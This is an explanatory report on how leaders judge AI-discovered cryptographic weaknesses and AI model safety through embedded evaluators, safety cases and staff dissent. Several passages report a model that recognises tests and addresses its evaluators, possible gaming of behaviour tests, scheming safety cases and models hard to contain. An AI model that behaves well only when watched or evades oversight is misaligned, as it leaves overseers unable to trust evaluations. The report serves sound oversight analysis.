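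Two days later Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that the discoveries were theirs. Researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models, and had promptly reported them to the US government. The companies said the weaknesses were in the underlying mathematics, were unrelated to the lattice papers and did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. They did not name any algorithm, and withheld their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries.

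### Who had checked it?

Nobody has said publicly who verified the mathematics, or how. The NSA had people who could do it, since it claims to employ more mathematicians than any other organization in the United States. Its warning implies that it believed the companies.

Whitehouse called the discovery valid but did not explain how the centre knew, and how much this confirmation adds depends on how the British reached it. If their own mathematicians worked through the findings, two governments have checked them. If they accepted an American summary, their agreement is more like that of the follower in Goldman's example, and mainly shows outsiders that a well-informed ally trusts the NSA on this.

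NIST's statement of confidence covers only the results "reported by Anthropic," which Reviery's *What OpenAI and Anthropic's cryptography statement says, and doesn't* (2026) takes to mean the published lattice papers. It isn't clear whether NIST had seen the secret findings. The explicit assurance that the new standards don't share the weaknesses therefore comes only from the two companies. There is good indirect evidence for it, though, because the NSA wants the government's most sensitive information moved onto those standards, and would be unlikely to want that if it thought they were weak too. *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (Valsorda, 2026), a cryptography engineer's reading of the NSA's wording, reached a similar conclusion on the day of the warning.

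The joint statement says that two companies separately found "weaknesses," but not whether they found the same one. If they did, the claim is very probably right, since both companies would have had to make the same mistake for it to be wrong. If they found different weaknesses, neither company's work confirms the other's.

The companies also said they would finish moving their own systems to the new standards in the first half of 2027, instead of several years later. Rushing to replace working systems is expensive, so this plan is evidence that the companies believe their own warning. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because they would have had to switch eventually and are paying only to do it sooner. Reviery also points out that outsiders have no obvious way to check whether the companies meet the date.

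Both companies sell AI models, and finding flaws that human cryptographers had missed is impressive advertising. Reviery sees no bad faith in this, but does see a reason for someone else to check the claim. The American and British agencies have no models to sell, so their support makes it very unlikely that the companies invented the discovery. Their support is much weaker evidence that the companies described the danger accurately, since the agencies have published no details either.

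In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, Soghoian (2026) writes that many cryptographers regard the NSA as a malicious actor, and asks whether it already knew about the weaknesses. Only people with access to classified information can answer that. But the NSA reads foreign messages, so it benefits when foreigners keep using weak codes. A public warning from the NSA to abandon them is more believable because it goes against part of the agency's interest.

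### Firms and the public

A few firms knew more than they could disclose. Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet security company Cloudflare, wrote that it had received a briefing, that the matter was "a big deal" and that he could not give all the details. He advised people to assume that the two main families of public-key methods, RSA and elliptic curves, were affected. Shostack (2026) says in *Pointers to cryptographic analysis* that Prince later walked this back and told people to follow the NSA's guidelines. On December 3 Cloudflare brought forward its own deadline for the switch, from 2029 to 2027.

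Paoletto reports in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* that eight companies, including Apple, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, publicly backed the government's call for a faster switch. Anthropic, OpenAI and Cloudflare were also among the eight, so their support was not independent confirmation. Outsiders can't tell how many of the others had seen any evidence.

Everyone else had to decide how fast to move without knowing what was wrong. The NCSC kept its timetable, which calls for organizations to move their highest-priority systems by the end of 2030, but Whitehouse stressed that the deadlines "aren't optional." In March, slides for NIST by Regenscheid (2026) had shown a proposal to discourage the old methods after 2030 and forbid them after 2035. By December, NIST was promising an earlier schedule and telling organizations to speed up, starting with high-risk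 systems.

The advice was easier to follow than most warnings from experts because the switch was already planned and only its timing had changed. Suppose finishing two years early would cost a firm an extra $1 million, and it would lose $50 million if someone read its records. Hurrying is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of that loss by more than 2 percentage points. A firm can estimate both dollar amounts, but it can't estimate how much hurrying would lower the risk without knowing which algorithm is weak and how weak it is. A hospital has more reason to hurry than a shop because its records stay sensitive for a lifetime.

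Hurrying the change also carries risks. Soghoian fears a rushed version of the work programmers did to prepare for the year 2000, without the years of planning and testing, and warns that important systems could go down in the process.

The public relied on official statements and guesswork. Valsorda compared the NSA's new advice with its standing recommendations and inferred that one common type of elliptic curve was probably broken or much weaker than people had thought. The security writer Bruce Schneier said a reliable source had told him something similar. The Financial Times reported that RSA was not affected, although Prince had told people to assume it was. Geller's *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (2026) quoted experts who said there was no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption. That fairly described the public evidence,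 but the people with better evidence weren't publishing it.

Traders reacted anyway. Bitcoin uses elliptic curves to prove that an owner has authorized a payment. *Prince* (Constantin, 2026) reports that its price was at a two-year low by December 3. When the companies issued their statement on December 5, the price rose from about $43,300 to nearly $44,700, but it lost the gain by mid-afternoon. The statement did not address whether bitcoin's mathematics was affected, so these prices are evidence of traders' fears rather than of the companies' findings.

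### Secrecy or wider review?

The case for secrecy is that this kind of flaw takes years to repair. A company can often fix faulty software with one update, but replacing a widely used algorithm means changing a huge number of devices and services. Anyone who learned the method in the meantime could use it. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said on a podcast that the government was right to decide "who sees what when." Whitehouse did not expect criminals to be able to exploit the discovery, and that expectation is more plausible while the method stays secret.

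The best reason to think the findings won't stay secret is also that two companies separately found such weaknesses within months, so a third probably can too. A source told Reuters that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones, according to Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). Soghoian told Reuters that "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math."

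Secrecy also keeps out people who might find a mistake, as it did when nobody sent Compton the calculations about igniting the air. Soghoian understands that the outside experts who know about the findings have promised to keep quiet and risk losing access if they speak. He wants the government to brief more cryptographers and let them talk, and he wants NIST, rather than the NSA, to speak for it. The companies wrote that cryptographic systems "earn trust by surviving repeated attempts to break them." The same is true of claims about how serious a weakness is, but very few people have been able to test this one so far.

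A company could in principle use an interactive proof, like the one with the two colored balls, to convince skeptics that it had a real attack without revealing how the attack worked. It would still have to tell them which algorithm it could attack, which the companies and the agencies are also keeping secret. The companies' statement quotes Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer who helped invent such proofs, for the view that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries.

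A simpler option is to repeat what Anthropic did in November, when it showed its lattice results to several specialists two weeks before everyone else. That may become harder under two rules the NSA was considering, which Reuters reported on December 6, citing two anonymous sources. One would require people in the AI industry to have security clearances for sensitive cryptographic work, and the other would give the agency a first look at significant findings. The sources also said that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already paused such research at the NSA's request. On December 8 the agency disputed reports that it had asked for a pause (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI after reports it asked labs*).

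If the NSA also required outside reviewers to hold security clearances, it could exclude some of the people best able to check the work. At least five of the 21 members of the group that reviewed the lattice results work in Singapore, Switzerland, Germany or France, and would probably find it very hard to get an American clearance.

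## Whom do AI developers and governments rely on to judge whether a model is safe?

The company that builds an AI model normally decides whether to release it, and the people who decide usually depend on tests that someone else ran. Under the Preparedness Framework that OpenAI published in April 2025, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation. OpenAI's leaders accept or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees them.

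These leaders receive test results, advice from their own safety staff and sometimes a safety case. Outsiders mostly see the system card, in which the company describes a new model's abilities, the tests it ran and the problems it found. A director or minister who reads these papers is in much the same position as the administrator in Miami, but must also consider that the model may behave differently when nobody is testing it.

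### Models that recognize a test

An AI model may behave better because it is being tested. In October 2026 Apollo Research, an organization that tests models for deception, examined Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Argon. Argon misbehaved much less often than earlier models, but it also wrote much more often that it might be in a test. At one point its written reasoning included the greeting "hello evaluators reading my chain-of-thought." The increase in remarks about being tested made Apollo less confident that the improvement was real.

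Suppose a model commits no sabotage in 1,000 tests. If it can't tell tests from real work, the result rules out, with 95 percent confidence, a sabotage rate above about 0.3 percent. If it recognizes 900 of the tests and would behave well in them regardless of how it acts in real work, only the other 100 count, and the limit rises to about 3 percent. Counting how often the model mentions being tested doesn't settle which case applies, because it may recognize a test without saying so.

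Training can also make good results misleading. Ajeya Cotra, who works at the evaluation group METR but was writing in a personal capacity, notes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) that it is hard to tell whether companies have just taught their models to game tests of good behavior. And a test can become too easy. Argon beat the human baselines and got nearly the highest possible score on Apollo's tests of its ability to sabotage AI research, so Apollo could no longer identify the limits of the model's abilities with much confidence.

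Outside testers often used to examine only the final version of a model, shortly before release. In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo argues that some of the worst dangers may arise earlier, while a company is using the model internally, and that many depend on how well the company monitors it. Its example is an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, which arose long before the final version existed. Apollo proposes embedded assessors, outside evaluators with continuing access inside a company under agreed rules. Apollo does this work itself, so it has an interest in the conclusion, but its point about timing is sound.

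### METR at Anthropic

The nonprofit METR had been reviewing Anthropic's risk reports for about a year before it got employee-like access. One of those reviews shows why a leader should ask for more than an assessor's verdict. In February 2026, Anthropic argued that its model Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field. In May, METR (2026) agreed with that conclusion but found the evidence in Anthropic's report inadequate.

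Anthropic had based its safety argument partly on a survey about how people used the model. METR thought the sample was too small and the questions too coarse to reveal much, and noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no." METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion if it had seen only the report. It agreed because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own tests. A director who heard only that METR agreed would not have learned that Anthropic's argument was weak, and the next model might need a stronger one.

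In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give embedded evaluators access similar to an employee's and compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks. The company announced in October that it had begun giving this access to a team from METR. It explained in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it couldn't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors. Evaluators would see that material and share their evidence and conclusions.

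Anthropic gave six employees of METR, a third-party evaluator, company equipment and a workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that they could use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk assessment team. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require them to remove some sensitive information, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026).

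METR soon showed how much that last condition matters. On November 5 it published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. This affects safety because faster progress leaves less time to test each model. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff had worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, starting in August. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data.

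METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a speedup near 1.3 or 3 times. One analysis of benchmark scores gave a speedup of 1.9 times, but results from other versions of the analysis ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the speedup.

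Readers could not check much of this, because Anthropic had removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers go faster. METR could state its main conclusions and say that the redactions affected important evidence, and it published a table of what it could and couldn't discuss. It also wrote that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so even if its summary is honest, readers must also trust its judgment. Redactions had mattered far less in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all provided internal models. In that report, METR said that no redacted information was important to its conclusions except where it noted otherwise.

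Access let METR compare what Anthropic said in public with what it wrote in private. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in August Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its work a good deal, but by less than a factor of two. In private, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. The public statement was consistent with the central estimate but left out most of the uncertainty, much as the summary of the foam analysis did at NASA.

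In late November Liam Byrne, who chairs the business committee of Britain's House of Commons, wrote to Anthropic about the redactions. White (2026), the head of Anthropic's British and Irish business, replied on December 4 that the company could not give the committee the full report or the missing information. She accepted that "this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off the company was still assessing.

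### Four assessors at OpenAI

In September, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, promised to match Anthropic's offer of employee-level access. On November 16, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it had reached agreements with four organizations and given each a different job.

METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Apollo will examine whether models could work covertly against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will study how well OpenAI's own tests detect problems such as deception. Goodfire, a company that analyzes the internal workings of models, will help monitor and debug training. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes these assignments and says Goodfire's looks a lot like contract work because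 its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers.

The terms differ enough that "embedded" tells a leader little by itself.

| Assessor | Team and time | Access | Limits on what it can publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Equal to 2.5 full-time staff for 11 weeks, for the November report | Employee-like | Anthropic can redact non-public information |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Six people for four months | What it needs for four agreed questions | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information and must confirm some statements by employees |
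| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks | A handful of models and selected tests | OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce can't publish results on internal-only models |

METR took no payment from Anthropic for the November report, though it used free tokens, the units companies use to meter model use. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that Transluce will take no payment either, though OpenAI will cover computing costs and lend equipment. OpenAI must approve the Transluce staff who take part and decides on their requests for further access, but Transluce will publicly report what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

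Apollo can't publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it some other way. But it may say that OpenAI declined to confirm something and explain how this limits its conclusions. Apollo calls these rights "meta-transparency" in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They are useful because a reader who knows that evidence is missing can lower her confidence, though she still won't know which way that evidence pointed.

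OpenAI can also ask assessors to delay publication. A delay may make sense while engineers fix a weakness, but a report published after a model's release can't inform the decision to release it. METR published its November report one week after its staff finished their work at Anthropic.

Mowshowitz welcomes the program but thinks it falls well short of Altman's promise. He reports that former OpenAI safety researchers found the conditions unacceptable. Transluce says its access is not comparable to "employee-like" access. It hopes for a fuller assessment in early 2027, although the details are not final.

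### What governments can demand

Embedded assessors work inside a company with the company's permission. Critics of Amodei's comparison with banking point out that a bank can't dismiss its supervisors. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not one, partly because Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority METR has.

Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body with its own technical staff, gives ministers advisers who don't work for the developers. But the government created it in 2023 without legal power to demand access to a model or stop a release, so it has relied on companies' cooperation.

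The European Commission has stronger powers. The Next Web reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* that the Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models and restrict their sale since August 2, 2026. It can also fine a provider up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The European Union's AI Act, which grants these powers, lets the Commission appoint independent experts to carry out evaluations on its behalf. Some lawyers argue that the Act's exemption for research covers companies' testing of their models. If they are right, the Commission's powers would be weakest over the stage of development that Apollo worries about most.

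A regulator can have the legal power to see evidence and still lack people who can interpret it. The FAA had full authority over the 737 MAX but failed to understand its software. The Commission could face the same problem, especially if it has to recruit experts from the small group that already advises the companies.

### An outside review of DeepMind's safety case

Outsiders can find faults in a safety argument with much less access than METR has. In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro couldn't cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals that its developers didn't intend. Google DeepMind reasoned that a model would need both situational awareness (an understanding of its own circumstances) and a talent for stealth equal to that of the best humans to cause such harm. Tests suggested that Gemini lacked at least one of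 these.

Six reviewers from the Arcadia Impact AI Governance Taskforce, the nonprofit SaferAI, and City St George's, University of London published *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* in April 2026. Each spent about a day a week on the review for three months. DeepMind clarified the main claim before they started and could comment on a draft near the end, but otherwise had little contact with them.

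The reviewers first read the case and wrote down their concerns separately, which kept them from copying each other. They then built a model of the system, worked out ways it could do harm and searched every step for defeaters. Two members each took one branch of the argument, then criticized each other's work. The team also wrote its own counterarguments.

People without expertise in AI can understand some of the gaps the reviewers found. DeepMind had not defined "severe harm," so the reviewers supplied a definition, which included losses above $1 billion or at least 100 deaths in a single incident. The case didn't make clear whether "the model" included the tools and memory that engineers might attach to it. It also didn't specify whether "internal deployment" meant a few research teams or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and runs services that much of the world depends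 on.

The most serious gap was in the first part of the argument. DeepMind assumed that people under ordinary oversight can't cause severe harm, and inferred that a model under similar oversight would need exceptional stealth to do so. It labeled the evidence for this "threat modelling and examples," but the reviewers found neither in the paper. They offered two counterexamples. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in Britain alone. In 2012, a bad software change cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million in 45 minutes.

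The Knight Capital loss was below the reviewers' billion-dollar threshold, and both cases were accidents. But in the CrowdStrike case, one careless change got past ordinary checks and did damage on that scale, so a hostile model might not need to be exceptionally stealthy to do the same.

The reviewers praised DeepMind for setting out its argument unusually clearly and publishing its tests, which made the review possible. They couldn't tell whether DeepMind had relied on the case when it released the model or meant it only as research. They recommended that anyone reviewing a safety case ask for a clear statement of what it is for and which decisions depend on it. They also wanted the case to include the conditions that would make it invalid, because developers are trying to give models some of the abilities that DeepMind said they lacked. By October 2026, when Argon was addressing its evaluators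 directly, it would have been much harder to argue that a model was safe because it lacked situational awareness.

### Asking leaders what they understand

A better safety case won't help much if the person who approves it doesn't understand it. In August 2026, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues proposed in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* that decision-makers write down what they do and don't understand. They worry that time pressure and AI tools that write plausible documents could leave a company with a polished safety case that nobody really understands.

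The decision-maker would produce a Personal Understanding Statement covering the safety argument, the system and its surroundings, the decision and its consequences, and the reasons for facing this decision rather than some alternative. For each part, she would say whether she has "direct grasp," meaning that she could reconstruct and defend it herself, or is relying on "warranted deference." Where she defers, she must understand what the part contributes to the argument and give reasons for trusting the people who produced it. General Groves's answer to the Senate would fail this test because he said he was relying on the best advisers but did not explain why they deserved his trust.

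She would also keep a list of what she doesn't understand and mark whether the decision depends on each item. For example, she may not know how a test works but need only its result. If the decision does depend on something she doesn't understand, she has to learn it, justify deferring to experts, or decline to decide.

Five abilities serve as tests of her grasp. The questions here are invented examples for a director who has to approve a new model.

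| Ability | A question for the director |
|---|---|
| Reason | Why do these test results support the claim that the model is safe? |
| Explain | Can you give the argument in your own words to someone who doubts it? |
| Predict | What changes if customers can connect the model to their email? |
| Challenge | What could make this argument fail? |
| Revise | How would the argument have to change if one of the tests turned out to be worthless? |

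Barrett and colleagues suggest making her defend the case without AI assistance, or giving her a plausible but flawed AI-written argument to see whether she spots the flaw. These tests should make it harder for her staff to write the whole statement for her.

They tried the method on two scenarios. In the first, an invented company called RobotCorp had to decide whether to let an AI agent write code for robots that work alongside people. Team members played the roles and considered the danger that the agent might scheme. The second was the argument in Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that building superhuman AI would lead to human extinction. They chose it to test the method where uncertainty and stakes are much higher. They found that they could apply the method to both scenarios, and that searching for gaps in understanding led to changes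 in the decision, the system and the safety argument.

The five tests have not been tried on real decision-makers, so nobody yet knows whether directors would pass them, or whether those who passed would make better decisions. The method's developers also ran the trials, so someone else needs to test it. Even so, a board could adopt the register now with little effort, and it would reveal when every director assumes that another one understands the technical part, which is common.

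### Dissent inside the companies

Assessors and boards both depend on employees who are willing to tell them about problems. On October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust." The Associated Press reported both sides of the dispute in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out."

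The researchers dispute that account and accuse the company of putting its interests before safety. According to Korbak, the company said the problem was how Korbak had communicated with METR. Korbak replied that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that what OpenAI had said about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

It is unclear who is right, and both accounts could be partly true, since someone can break a confidentiality rule while trying to report a danger. Either way, the firings could discourage other employees from speaking up. If staff don't know exactly what they may tell an assessor, the cautious ones will say less, and the assessor may mistake their silence for a lack of problems. NASA learned that a formal right to dissent isn't enough when people fear the consequences of using it. OpenAI's November protocols cover discussions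 with employees, so a director could ask whether the protocols protect someone who shares too much in good faith.

Six weeks later, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many employees of the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be safely released. Both reportedly had models that were far more powerful than their public ones and had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold back, and that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe.

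Employees often gain financially from successful releases, which makes their doubts more believable. But the word "many" leaves the number of employees with doubts unclear, and people with strong fears may be more willing to talk to a reporter. Boeing's internal survey at least gave its leaders a figure for how many engineers had felt undue pressure. A board could have an outside assessor run an anonymous survey of everyone who works on the strongest models, asking whether they would release each one and why.

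### Whether boards and ministers get what they need

OpenAI's directors are better placed than most ministers to judge whether a model is safe. Transluce will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and can complain to the committee directly about access. The public report can't include results on internal-only models, the kind that worried the employees in the Axios story. The committee should still have its own adviser to read the findings, because a fuller report is of limited use if directors can't tell which omissions or assumptions matter.

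A minister who gets only the redacted reports knows a good deal about the assessors but too little about their evidence. METR's conclusion about Anthropic gives her good reason to believe that research there has sped up considerably, but much weaker reason to believe that the speedup is close to twofold or that AI caused 80 percent of it. She can't safely base a decision on those numbers.

Anthropic could improve on this by letting the AI Security Institute read METR's full report in confidence and say publicly whether the evidence supports it. White did not address this possibility in her letter. METR (2026) had done something similar in March for readers of Anthropic's report on sabotage risks. It read the unredacted version and assessed the redactions, including whether it agreed with the stated reasons for them. Someone other than METR needs to do the same for METR's November report.

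Cotra would go further by having assessors publish as much of their evidence as possible. She doubts that "verification" is the right word yet, because companies' claims about losing control of AI are too vague for anyone to confirm or refute. In her view, outsiders may have to trust that METR isn't lying, but they shouldn't also have to trust its scientific judgment. Publication would also let them see which evaluators are competent. Her standard is a good one for ministers, but it has limits when publishing the evidence would help a rival or an attacker.

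The assessors aren't independent enough of the companies to rule out shared errors. METR assesses both Anthropic and OpenAI, so one blind spot could affect both assessments. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to AI company employees and that it shares a research center with some of them. Apollo has done joint research with OpenAI. OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, but Goodfire turned it down. Anthropic says its evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company, which addresses one conflict of interest but not friendship or the fear of losing access.

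METR's conduct is evidence against the harsher view that it merely makes Anthropic look good. It called the company's evidence inadequate and told readers how much Anthropic had redacted. METR also says that one of its staff spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. But Anthropic could accept both of METR's main conclusions described here, and White wrote that the company broadly agreed with the November report. METR's independence would face a harder test if, shortly before Anthropic planned to release a model, METR concluded that the model was unsafe.

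Hardly anyone without ties to the industry has studied the strongest models up close, so leaders can't solve this by excluding everyone who has such ties. They can add people from other fields for the parts of a review that don't require close access to a model. The DeepMind review took about four person-months, less work than a routine consultancy report for a minister might take. Safety engineers could review every safety case in the same way, and statisticians could check the surveys and error ranges, while embedded assessors focus on evidence only they can see.
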